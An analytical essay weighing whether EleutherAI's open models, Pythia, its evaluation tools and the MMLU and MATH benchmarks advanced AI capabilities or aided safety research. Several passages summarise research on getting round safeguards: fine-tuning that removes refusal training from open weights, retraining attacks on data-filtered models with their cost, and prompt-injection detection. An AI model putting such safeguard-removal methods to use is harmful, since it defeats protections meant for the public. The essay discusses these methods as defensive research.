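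The 99% claim also fits rival labs better than investors. The labs quickly understood GPT-3's importance. But if the people who credit ChatGPT with billions of dollars in extra investment are right, much of that money had still not arrived two years after the GPT-3 paper. The paper's share of the damage would then be smaller than EleutherAI thought, but EleutherAI's own share would not be much larger, because its models never drew nearly as much attention as ChatGPT.

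### Secrecy, products and misuse

EleutherAI expected a few powerful actors to do nearly all the harm, guessing that the most dangerous 1% would cause more than 99% of it. It thought nobody could keep the technology from those with money. Black and colleagues add that the companies withholding models were saying other people should not have them, without proposing to give them up themselves.

EleutherAI therefore called the restrictions "security through obscurity". It argued that they barely hindered large companies and did not address worse threats, such as troll farms and recommendation algorithms that spread disinformation. It called language models a kind of "Photoshop for text" and said that nobody had solved the problem of fake photographs by banning Photoshop.

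Shevlane disagrees, arguing that a company that offers a model through an API, running it on its own servers, can allow one use, block another and change the rules when something goes wrong. A government can then regulate that company. Neither can do much once the weights are public. In her Senate statement, Biderman answered arguments of this kind by saying that the safety filters on commercial models are easy to get around and do more to make models look safe than to make them safe. She is right that determined people can beat such filters, but even a weak barrier may stop the many misusers who are not determined.

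In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher further trained GPT-J on more than three years of posts from 4chan, a message board known for extreme content, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*. He then let the resulting bot, GPT-4chan, post on the board. The incident record in OECD's *AI Bot Trained on 4chan Floods Forum with Hate Speech* (2022) reports that the bot made around 15,000 toxic and racist posts in 24 hours. Hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed a statement condemning him (The Gradient, 2022).

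People disagreed about how much harm Kilcher had done. Fortune (2022) reported that he asked a critic for a concrete instance of harm and complained that he got no answer. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, said that the bot had added to 4chan's echo chamber and that it was "not impossible" that it had pushed somebody over the edge. This is weak evidence of serious harm, but the episode shows that one person without a lab could turn a research model into a source of hate speech, and EleutherAI had no way to withdraw the model.

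In 2023 a seller on criminal forums advertised WormGPT, a chatbot for writing fraudulent emails, and said it ran on GPT-J. Such fraudsters could not have trained a model like this themselves, which counts against the view that only rich actors matter. By then, though, they could choose from several stronger open models, so GPT-J probably gave them little they would otherwise have lacked.

When GPT-NeoX-20B came out, Leahy acknowledged that existing models could already cause harms such as spam, astroturfing (fake grassroots campaigns) and chatbot addiction, according to Analytics India Magazine. He saw these harms as a reason to speed up safety research.

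Businesses used the models too. Anlatan built its first product, the story-writing service NovelAI, on them. Anlatan and CoreWeave then set up GooseAI, which sold access to EleutherAI's models and offered GPT-NeoX-20B a week before the public could download it. EleutherAI had agreed to the delay to thank the donors of its computing power. Another company, Mantium, ran GPT-J on Amazon's cloud. When it announced GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI (2022) called it a research artifact and advised against putting it into products "without careful consideration", but the licence allowed anyone to do so. These companies were far behind the frontier, and there is no sign that their products put pressure on the leading labs.

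### The model EleutherAI would not release

EleutherAI said it would keep a model of unprecedented size, "say one quadrillion parameters", private, because nobody could know what such a system might be able to do. This promise did not restrict the group in practice, because a quadrillion parameters is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3 and 50,000 times that of GPT-NeoX-20B.

Leahy later described a stricter rule against releasing any model or capability that would push the frontier forward. All three models were well within it. GPT-NeoX-20B was only the 13th largest language model of its type when Black and colleagues wrote their paper. Leahy also said that EleutherAI had discovered at least two capability advances before anyone else and kept them secret. It later published one of them, chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps before answering.

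If his account is right, the group showed restraint, but it was badly set up to keep secrets because almost all of its discussions took place on a Discord server that anyone could join. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that EleutherAI could not examine everything said there as carefully as it examined its major releases, and that it relied on the community's norms instead.

### How much did the releases advance capabilities?

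Hobbhahn and Räuker raised this question in a forum post about safety work that accelerates AI. A member of EleutherAI replied that the group's contribution to AGI capabilities was "very small", partly because its models were so far behind the frontier. Black and colleagues expect this because the organisations pushing capabilities hardest already had better models, and because the most important knowledge was that scaling worked at all, while many teams could manage the engineering.

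The claim is convincing for the weights. DeepMind had little to gain from a model that scored so far below Gopher.

At least one frontier lab learned something useful from EleutherAI's techniques. Each layer of a GPT-style model has a part called attention, which relates words to one another, and a second part called the feed-forward network. GPT-3 computes attention first and then the feed-forward network. GPT-J's developers changed this so that the model computes both at once, which made training about 15% faster. Google used the same arrangement in PaLM, the very large model it announced in April 2022, and credited GPT-J's developers for it.

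Shevlane writes that the compute behind leading AI systems had grown about 10 billion-fold since 2010, which means it doubled about every four months. By a rough calculation, the 15% gain is about a fifth of a doubling, so it equals less than one month of that growth, at one lab. Google's engineers might also have found the trick themselves.

EleutherAI also promoted rotary embeddings, a way of representing in a model how far apart two words are. Meta's developers named GPT-Neo as their inspiration for using them in LLaMA. But other researchers had invented and published the method, so labs could have learned of it without EleutherAI.

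People and companies also learned from the project. Ben Wang joined OpenAI to work on language models, and Stability AI hired most of the members with experience in image generation. Leo Gao also joined OpenAI, but to work on alignment. Leahy said EleutherAI had led five of its core people to change jobs, four of whom went into alignment.

The volunteers' help to CoreWeave may have mattered more than any of this. CoreWeave had no machine-learning engineers, and the volunteers showed it what it needed for training large models. It later became a major supplier of computing power to frontier labs. But it had already decided to enter the business and could have hired engineers, so EleutherAI probably saved it some months at most. Nobody seems to have estimated this effect.

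In her statement to the US Senate, Biderman describes the role of open researchers very differently. She calls them the "core innovation engine" of AI and says that the key components of every large language model came from people who released their work openly. She asks the government to give such researchers much more computing power so that the United States can "return to the forefront of innovation". She also regrets that Google did not release Minerva, a language model for mathematics, and describes EleutherAI's effort to reproduce it as important work.

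Her statement does not strictly contradict the claim that EleutherAI had a very small effect. By open source researchers she means everyone who publishes freely, including the Google employees who invented the transformer, the design behind GPT-3. Together they can drive a field even if each group adds little. But if they do, asking for more of them to be funded means asking for faster progress. People who want AI to advance more slowly can accept everything she says about open research and conclude that there should be less of it.

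### Careless users, a refused grant and the fear of a norm

Hobbhahn and Räuker accepted that EleutherAI's models would help safety research, but objected that access could also benefit careless researchers. They also estimated from a keyword search that only about one in 100 AI papers is about safety. If the people who download open models resemble the field as a whole, nearly all of them will use the models for something other than safety research.

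EleutherAI answered that its releases mainly help people outside the frontier labs. This is a good answer to the worry about speeding up the frontier, but it doesn't address careless outsiders such as Kilcher, who gain as much from access as careful ones do.

Some funders shared the critics' doubts. Leahy applied for EleutherAI funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from AI and other threats to humanity's future. A member of the fund later recalled telling him that the project mostly seemed to be capabilities research, but that the fund would be interested in alignment research by some of the same people. Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder with similar concerns, later recommended a three-year, $2.6 million grant for EleutherAI's interpretability research.

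The refusal shows how potential funders who worried about AI risk saw the project, but it is not evidence of the models' later effects. It probably didn't slow EleutherAI down much, because the group was shorter of GPUs than of money, and Google and CoreWeave supplied the GPUs.

Critics also feared that open replication would become normal. Before EleutherAI existed, Leahy trained his own version of GPT-2 but kept it private after people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety nonprofit, persuaded him that releasing it would set a bad precedent. In March 2021 Jack Clark, who had led OpenAI's policy team, criticised Google for supporting the GPT-3 replication. He wrote that Google publishes principles for responsible AI, yet its chip-lending programme was helping to release ethically difficult models in a way that let the company "sidestep accountability".

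Some evidence supports the fear. Leahy said that several open-source groups had split off from EleutherAI or were loosely related to it, that they released things by default, and that he strongly disagreed with them. GPT-NeoX-20B was once the largest public language model, but by the end of 2022 it was tied for sixth largest.

But the practice is older than EleutherAI. As Shevlane explains, AI researchers had long expected one another to publish their code and models, and OpenAI broke with that custom when it put GPT-3 behind an API. Meta had its own reasons for releasing OPT and might well have done so without EleutherAI. EleutherAI probably helped to keep the custom alive for large models while companies were abandoning it, but it is very hard to say how much difference that made.

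### What Leahy did next

Leahy launched Conjecture in March 2022, a month after GPT-NeoX-20B came out, and gave it almost the opposite policy on sharing research. Under Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, employees mark every project as secret, private or public. They may share secret projects only with selected individuals and private ones only with selected groups. The policy is meant to limit the spread of ideas that would bring AGI closer. Conjecture also does not release its models by default. Leahy reasoned that serious work on alignment will almost certainly turn up ways to make AI more capable, and that nobody can take an idea back after publishing it.

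Some critics saw this as a leap from one extreme to the other without substantial new evidence. Leahy denied that his beliefs had changed much. He said that EleutherAI under his leadership had always decided case by case what to release, and had chosen to release language models of a particular size for particular reasons. Conjecture was stricter partly because a company can keep secrets in a way that an open community of volunteers cannot.

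He was less certain about the releases themselves. "It may have been a mistake to release GPT-J," he said in an interview after founding Conjecture, though he did not think it was one. He pointed to the interpretability papers that used EleutherAI's models, and to the practical knowledge from training them, which helped him set up Conjecture. He also thought that people who blamed EleutherAI for drawing attention to scaling were judging with hindsight, because researchers at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind had understood the importance of scaling very quickly.

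EleutherAI stopped trying to build the largest open model. Several of its leaders had left, and by late 2022 other groups were releasing models as big as GPT-3. The remaining members felt, as EleutherAI put it, that "the torch had been passed", and that they could now do the research they had wanted the models for.

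## Pythia and EleutherAI's later research tools

EleutherAI's turn to research began with Pythia, a suite of language models it published in December 2022. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) explains that the suite was meant to let researchers study how a model develops during training and how that development differs between small and large models.

### Models built for study

Pythia comes in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. For each version of the dataset, all the models were trained on the same text in the same order, with about 2.1 million tokens per step and 300 billion in all. EleutherAI saved 154 copies of each model, called checkpoints: one before training, one after each of steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and one after every 1,000th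 step. It also released a tool that shows which text a model was trained on at any step.

Biderman and colleagues compared Pythia with the other commonly used suites. The last column gives the number of checkpoints for the model in each suite that had the fewest.

| Suite | Smallest model | Largest model | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 1.5 billion | 1 |
| T5 | 60 million | 11 billion | 1 |
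| OPT | 125 million | 175 billion | 2 |
| BLOOM | 560 million | 176 billion | 8 |
| GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX | 125 million | 20 billion | 30 |
| Pythia | 70 million | 12 billion | 154 |

Pythia lets researchers find the step at which a model learned something, look up the data it was training on at the time, and check whether a larger model learned it sooner. Biderman and colleagues found that a passage's position in the training data made no difference to whether a model memorised it. They also found that models with at least 2.8 billion parameters did better on questions whose terms were common in the training data, but only after 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. Smaller models largely lacked this link. They reduced gender bias on a benchmark by repeating the last 7% or 21% of training with most pronouns changed to feminine ones.

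Little of this helps anyone build a product. A company that wants a chatbot needs one good set of final weights and has no use for 153 less-trained versions. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the 16 models together took about 8.9 × 10²² operations to train, more than GPT-NeoX-20B did. A developer who cared only about performance would have used all of that compute to train one model. EleutherAI also used the same design at every size, although it expected one feature of the design to make the smaller models worse. The models still performed about as well as OPT models of the same size.

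Some people used Pythia for capabilities work. Its licence allowed commercial use, and in April 2023 the software company Databricks turned the largest model into a chatbot, Dolly 2.0. Meta's licence for LLaMA ruled out commercial use at the time, but three months later Meta released Llama 2, which companies could use. Pythia is also a convenient baseline for people who invent new model designs. The Mamba paper, which introduced an alternative to the transformer, compared its models with Pythia. Without Pythia, Mamba's developers would have had to train the comparison models themselves, which would have cost money but probably not taken much time.

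In its training runs, EleutherAI also found a faster way to train small models, which other developers could use directly. For models with less than a billion parameters, it processed four to eight times the usual amount of text at each step and saw no problems, although many had believed that this would make small models train badly. It could therefore spread the work over more chips and finish up to ten times sooner. Frontier labs train small models as trials, so this may have saved them some time. It did little for their largest models, which already processed large amounts of text at each step.

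### What researchers found with the models

One of the best-known results concerns where a model stores facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave a model prompts, such as one about the Space Needle's city, and recorded its internal states. They ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, which usually led to a wrong answer, then restored the original states one at a time to see which brought the right answer back. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring one state in a middle layer recovered 8.7 of them. The feed-forward networks in the middle layers accounted for most of this effect.

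The team then treated a weight matrix W in one of these networks as a memory that turns a key (the subject) into a value (what the model recalls about it). To insert a new fact, they looked for the new matrix Ŵ that disturbs the other memories least:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

K and V contain the existing keys and values, and k\* and v\* are the new pair. The researchers used this method, called ROME, to make a model write about the physicist Pierre Curie as if he had worked in medicine, even when they reworded the prompt. The model still gave the same field as before for another physicist.

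The ROME researchers did nearly all of this work on GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. They also tested ROME on EleutherAI's larger GPT-J, where its overall score was slightly higher (91.5, against 89.2 on GPT-2 XL). The finding would therefore have been almost as strong without GPT-J.

The group's next paper relied more on EleutherAI. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduces a way to change thousands of facts at once and tests it on GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave the intended answer 96.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% for ROME. But Meta's OPT models had been available for about five months by then and could have been used instead. Later work on fact editing, such as *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024), used LLaMA as well as GPT-J.

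It is less clear how much fact editing has helped safety. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) cites evidence that the places this kind of tracing identifies are not always the best places to edit. That weakens the claim that tracing shows where a model stores a fact. Editing facts in bulk could also help a company keep a commercial model up to date.

EleutherAI's own researchers developed the tuned lens, which shows what a model would predict if it stopped partway through its layers. An older technique, the logit lens, feeds the internal state h after a given layer straight into the model's output step. This works fairly well on GPT-2 but badly on GPT-Neo and BLOOM. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, added a correction for each layer:

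TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

They trained A and b to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction. In an example from GPT-Neo, the tuned lens produced sensible predictions before layer 21, but the logit lens produced none. They also used the way Pythia 12B's predictions changed between layers to try to detect prompt injections, which are inputs that tell a model to ignore its instructions. This worked perfectly or almost perfectly on five of nine tasks, but an existing method did at least as well on eight of the nine.

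Most of this work could have used other models, and Belrose and colleagues also trained lenses for GPT-2, OPT, BLOOM and LLaMA. For OPT they needed help from a member of Meta's team, because Meta had not published the relevant data. One experiment did depend on Pythia. They examined 143 checkpoints of Pythia 12B to find out whether a model takes more layers to answer the questions it was slowest to learn, and on every task it tended to. They could not have traced this in such detail with OPT or BLOOM.

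Sparse autoencoders, which have probably influenced later research more than the tuned lens, address a different problem. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained a small extra network to rebuild each internal state x from a few entries in a dictionary:

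c = ReLU(Mx + b), x̂ = Mᵀc

The rows of M are the dictionary's entries, c gives the amount of each entry, and ReLU replaces negative amounts with zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt state x̂, and the second penalises using many entries at once. The team worked mainly on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To test whether an entry had a clear meaning, they had a language model describe the text that activated it, then measured how well the description predicted the entry's activity on other text. The entries scored better than the alternatives in early layers, but this advantage almost disappeared by the last layer. Some entries were very specific. One responded only to apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to write an "s" next.

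The researchers could have used the smallest GPT-2 model for this work, though Pythia-70M took less compute to run and its training text was public. Anthropic published a similar result a few weeks later, using a small model it had trained itself. The project also grew out of EleutherAI's Discord server, and three of the five researchers listed EleutherAI as an affiliation, which EleutherAI allows volunteers to do. Its community may have helped them more than Pythia did.

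Open Philanthropy recommended its grant to EleutherAI for this line of research. Over four years (Biderman had said three), the grant was to let Nora Belrose, who led the work on the tuned lens, study interpretability and hire others to help. This suggests that Open Philanthropy valued EleutherAI's interpretability work, but the grant was not for building or releasing larger models. Open Philanthropy also supported the fact-editing research.

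### *Deep Ignorance*

Most developers try to make a model safe after pretraining, for instance by training it to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with the weights can usually undo this with a few hundred steps of further training. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about its research on this problem, calls such safeguards "trivial to bypass" in open models. EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never been trained on dangerous material.

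O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used biology as their example. They had a language model from Meta list key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of the terms. The strong version of their filter removed every match, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. In a weaker version, a small classifier reviewed the matches from the final phase, and the filter removed only 4.96% of that phase's documents. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

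The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, using Pythia's design and 550 billion tokens each. It measured their knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a version that hid the options, on which the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. On general tests, they did as well as the model trained on unfiltered data.

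The researchers then attacked the models by training them on the documents about biological threats. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly broke those safeguards, but it had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

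An attacker could still afford this. The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost roughly $100 to rent. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get, noting that WMDP's makers spent over $200,000 on its data and tests. But *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) summarises a study in which training open models on harmless answers from well-guarded frontier models recovered up to 71% of the gap in harmful capability. If that also works on filtered models, attackers may need less specialist data than O'Brien and colleagues suggest.

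A filtered model can also use dangerous information in its prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful text, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. The team also tried adding false biology to the training data, which did not help and often raised the filtered models' scores. Filtering seems to work better against precise knowledge than against general behaviour such as toxic language, where earlier studies found that filtered models were sometimes easier to attack.

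The researchers could not use an existing open model for this study because they had to control the training data from the start. EleutherAI had the skills to train new models, and CoreWeave donated GPUs for developing the filters. Companies could have done the same, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites a study of data filtering that Anthropic published in the same month. EleutherAI's advantage was that it shared more of its work. O'Brien and colleagues write that none of the frontier developers who had mentioned filtering gave precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. EleutherAI released its models and code but withheld the filtered data as a precaution.

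Other researchers have since extended the work. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. In its experiments, removing viral proteins from the training data of biological models with up to 3 billion parameters made the models worse at modelling viral proteins but not other proteins. Restoring the lost ability took more resources in larger models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also cites the result in its advice on making open models safer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), major developers have begun to use such methods, but how well the methods work against real attackers remains uncertain.

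*Deep Ignorance* probably did almost nothing to speed up general capabilities, since filtering only removes knowledge and the models were weaker than other open models of their size. Critics could still object that better safeguards give companies a reason to release more powerful open models. The safeguards would help if companies were going to release those models anyway, but would do harm if they persuaded companies to release them.

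In late 2026, EleutherAI is still working on safeguards for open models. It also studies deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and models' awareness of being tested, and runs a programme called the Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator with the safety nonprofit FAR.AI. Kyle O'Brien, who led the training and filtering for *Deep Ignorance*, has been building Geodesic Research, a new lab for safety research that needs a lot of computing power.

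### Software and methods that companies used

Companies can use EleutherAI's software to build commercial models more easily than they can use its research papers. EleutherAI wrote the GPT-NeoX library to train a model across many chips and later used it for Pythia. The start-ups Stability AI and Together also used it to train open models. There is no sign that a frontier lab trained a leading model with it, and such labs had other options. *Levanter* (Hall, Zhou and Liang, 2023) describes GPT-NeoX as one of many derivatives of NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and mentions alternatives from Meta and the start-up MosaicML. A company without GPT-NeoX could have started from Megatron-LM itself, probably with a delay of a few weeks.

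The LM Evaluation Harness, which runs a model through many benchmarks under fixed rules, has been more influential. Developers' scores can't be compared fairly unless they follow the same rules. For example, MMLU labels its answer choices with letters, and EleutherAI found that scoring a model on the full text of the answers instead of the letters could raise its result by about as much as increasing its size from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the harness for its Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked thousands of open models, many of them from companies. EleutherAI has also listed NVIDIA and Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, among the organisations that use the harness internally.

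Safety researchers need tools like the harness too. O'Brien and colleagues used the harness to check that filtering had not damaged general abilities, and Belrose and colleagues used it in their tests of prompt injection. But it also makes it easier to raise benchmark scores by trial and error, because a developer can change the training data or the model and quickly see whether the scores go up. This probably helped developers of open models more than frontier labs, which already had ways to do this. OpenAI, for example, had tested GPT-3 on dozens of tasks before the harness existed.

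EleutherAI promoted but did not invent rotary embeddings, which spread to more powerful models. The method encodes the distance between two words by rotating the vectors a model uses to compare them, each by an angle that depends on the word's position. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues described the method as widely used, citing Google's PaLM among other models.

Models with rotary embeddings tend to fail on texts much longer than those they trained on, because the longer texts produce rotations that did not occur in training. In 2023 researchers from EleutherAI, Nous Research (an open-model group) and the University of Geneva published YaRN, a method that rescales the rotations so that a model can handle longer texts after a little more training. They reported that it needed about a tenth as much training text as earlier methods. DeepSeek used YaRN to extend its V3 model's limit from about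 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, and OpenAI used it in its open gpt-oss models.

YaRN is a stronger example of capabilities spillover than Pythia, since leading companies used it to give their models a valuable ability. But EleutherAI was only one contributor, and Meta had published a simpler way to do much the same thing about two months earlier. Without YaRN, companies would probably have used more computing power on this stage of training or found a similar improvement within months.

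### After companies released strong open models

EleutherAI's original reason for releasing models became much weaker in 2023, when Meta released LLaMA and then Llama 2. Researchers who only need the weights of a capable model now have much better choices. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best open models are about a year behind the best closed ones. Outside researchers have, for example, studied the safety of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model close to the frontier.

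Pythia stayed useful for longer because companies that release weights seldom publish all the training data or a long series of checkpoints. The first comparable releases came from other open research groups. LLM360 published its Amber model with 360 checkpoints in December 2023, and the Allen Institute for AI followed with OLMo in February 2024. Without Pythia, researchers who study training would therefore have waited about a year longer for such a release, and perhaps more if the later projects learned from Pythia. Frontier labs would hardly have waited at all, because they could save checkpoints of their own models. On this point the evidence supports EleutherAI's claim that its work helped outsiders much more than it helped the labs.

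The benefit has narrowed as models have improved. Pythia is still useful for studying memorisation or how a model acquires a skill, but its models are too weak for much of the research on deception and awareness of testing that EleutherAI now does. EleutherAI needs more capable models for that work, and most of those come from companies. The *Deep Ignorance* models have a similar limitation. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training them soon after they reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, and say that larger and more capable models are needed to test how well filtering works as models improve.

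## MMLU and MATH as targets for language models

EleutherAI's test harness runs models through benchmarks that other people wrote. For years the most prominent of these was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and six colleagues published in September 2020. In March 2021, Hendrycks and seven colleagues published MATH, a set of competition problems. Critics worry mainly that such tests give developers a target, an effect much harder to trace than the use of a dataset or an open model.

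### An exam in 57 subjects

MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, on subjects such as elementary mathematics, professional law, nutrition and US foreign policy. Students collected them by hand from practice exams and other free online sources. One of the easier questions is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76, because both ends count. In a harder one, a patient has low blood calcium after surgery for thyroid cancer, and the task is to identify which damaged blood vessel explains it.

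*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes how to score a model. The prompt names the subject, gives up to five solved examples, and ends with the new question. The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D, and the most probable letter counts as its answer. The overall score is the percentage of the 14,079 test questions that the model answers correctly. Researchers use the remaining questions as solved examples and to adjust their settings.

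Random guessing on MMLU yields a score of about 25%. When the benchmark was released, the three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored about the same as guessing, and the largest scored 43.9%. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model that had already trained on other question sets, scored 48.9%. Online workers with no special knowledge scored 34.5%. The MMLU team estimated that experts would score 89.8%, using the results of top exam candidates where it could find them and "an educated guess" where it couldn't.

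MATH has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. In one, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must find how many different pairs he can choose (seven). Each problem comes with a worked solution that ends with the answer in a box, so a program can check a model's answer. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reported that language models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked mathematics got 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

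### Where the tests came from

Hendrycks described the origins of both tests in a 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*. He had been making a test of ethical understanding, but models were starting to do well on it. He wanted trickier cases, so he gathered perhaps 2,000 questions on criminal law and tort law (which covers civil wrongs such as negligence). He then decided to add almost any exam written for people, and the team "copy and pasted lots of data for a month". Models were much worse at science and mathematics than at other subjects, so the group collected MATH next.

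He also recalled that language researchers disliked MMLU at first because they expected it to encourage developers to make models that memorised the internet instead of learning language better. So some people thought from the beginning that MMLU would change what developers built, though their concern was not AI risk.

The MMLU paper gives a more conventional reason for making the test. Models had matched people on two earlier sets of language tasks, GLUE and SuperGLUE, within about a year of each one's release, but were clearly still worse than people at understanding language as a whole. Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted to measure what models learn in pretraining and find their blind spots. They hoped MMLU would be an "enduring and informative goalpost". They reused material from an ethics test in a subject called Moral Scenarios, though they don't say that MMLU grew out of one. They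 found the models' weakness in law and morality especially worrying, and wrote that future systems must do well on these subjects to be aligned with human values.

The two accounts are compatible, and neither presents MMLU mainly as a defence against dangerous AI. Hendrycks does seem to count it as safety work. In the interview he said that his earlier invention GELU, a component used in many language models, was capabilities research, and that he had focused on safety ever since. The linguist Emily Bender disputes the value of MMLU's moral questions. She told The Markup that a model that labels wrong acts as wrong has not thereby been shown to have good values or to be safe to use.

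The MATH paper more openly aims to improve models. It provides worked solutions so that developers can train models on them, along with 23 GB of easier exercises for pretraining. Pretraining on these exercises let a model with 0.1 billion parameters do about as well as one 130 times larger. The paper estimates that, if existing trends continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40%, and concludes that progress would require "new algorithmic advancements from the broader research community". To people worried that safety work will speed up capabilities, this reads like a request for capabilities research.

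Everyone who made MMLU and MATH worked or studied at a university, and Hendrycks's nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, did not exist until 2022. Strictly speaking, neither test supports a charge against a nonprofit. But the critics object to safety-minded people advancing capabilities, whoever employs them. Fellowships from the US National Science Foundation and from Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work, supported Hendrycks while he worked on MMLU. The timing matters more for judging Humanity's Last Exam, a harder exam that the Center for AI Safety later helped to make, because by then the center knew how developers had used MMLU.

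### Training on the questions

MMLU's makers deliberately left out a large training set because they wanted to test what models had already learned from reading. They also tried to improve a small model's legal knowledge, with little success. The model scored 32.8% on the Professional Law task after training on about 2,000 extra law questions, and 36.1% when it was also trained on 1.6 million summaries of court cases.

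MATH came with 7,500 training problems. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI mixed some of them into GPT-4's training data to improve its mathematical reasoning, along with problems from GSM8K, its own set of school-level questions. Together, these problems made up a tiny fraction of the training data. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Hendrycks, had tested GPT-4 before its release and remembered it putting its final answers in boxes, as MATH does. Hendrycks thought it had picked this up from the training problems. He guessed that a lab would have to spend "several million dollars" to collect such a set itself.

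At a total cost of $3 million, each problem would cost $400. That seems high, because the problems already existed and, according to the MATH paper, many were on a public website. A lab would mostly have had to pay people to gather, check and consistently format them. A company training models like GPT-4 could have afforded even several million dollars.

OpenAI soon built a much larger dataset on top of MATH. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to MATH problems and had people mark each step as right, wrong or ambiguous. This produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To have enough problems, the team moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into the training data and kept only 500 for testing. It used the labels to train a reward model, which grades another model's work. For each step i of a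 solution, the reward model estimates pᵢ, the probability that the step is correct. The grade for a solution with k steps is the product of these:

grade = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

GPT-4 generated up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and the reward model selected the one with the highest grade. One doubtful step was enough to lower a solution's grade. The selected solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems. A reward model trained only on whether final answers were right selected correct solutions less often.

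Lightman and colleagues also tested the reward models on about 230 questions from recent exams in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics. The step-by-step reward model chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the other reward model. What it had learned from MATH therefore helped in other subjects, which counts as a gain in general capabilities. The researchers saw a safety benefit as well, because training on individual steps rewards a model for reasoning that people can follow and have approved. They also published all the labels.

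Other researchers adapted MATH's problems to train their own models. *MAmmoTH* (2023) describes 260,000 training examples, including about 7,000 human-written solutions from MATH and another 7,000 in which GPT-4 solved problems by writing programs. For *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities* (2024), researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to generate 480,000 new examples from MATH's training set. After training on such data, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 beat an early version of GPT-4, which had scored 52.6% on MATH. Developers of open models thus narrowed the gap with OpenAI on MATH, although they needed another OpenAI model to do it.

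Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, learn partly by reinforcement learning. The model tries a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. MATH suits this well because a program can check the answers. *Echo Chamber* (2025) trained small models on MATH this way and concluded that the process amplifies behaviours learned in pretraining. If that is also true of larger models, MATH mostly helped developers draw out abilities their models already had. Users would still get a more capable model, but other problems with checkable answers might have worked too.

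Researchers also reused OpenAI's labels. *OpenR* (2024), an open toolkit for building reasoning models, trained its reward model on them and two other datasets. Others tried to replace human labels with automatically generated ones. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reports that a version of Google's Gemini Pro got 69.4% on the 500 remaining test problems with such labels, compared with 67.6% with OpenAI's. Google had a slightly better substitute about a year after OpenAI released its labels, but still used MATH to show that the substitute worked.

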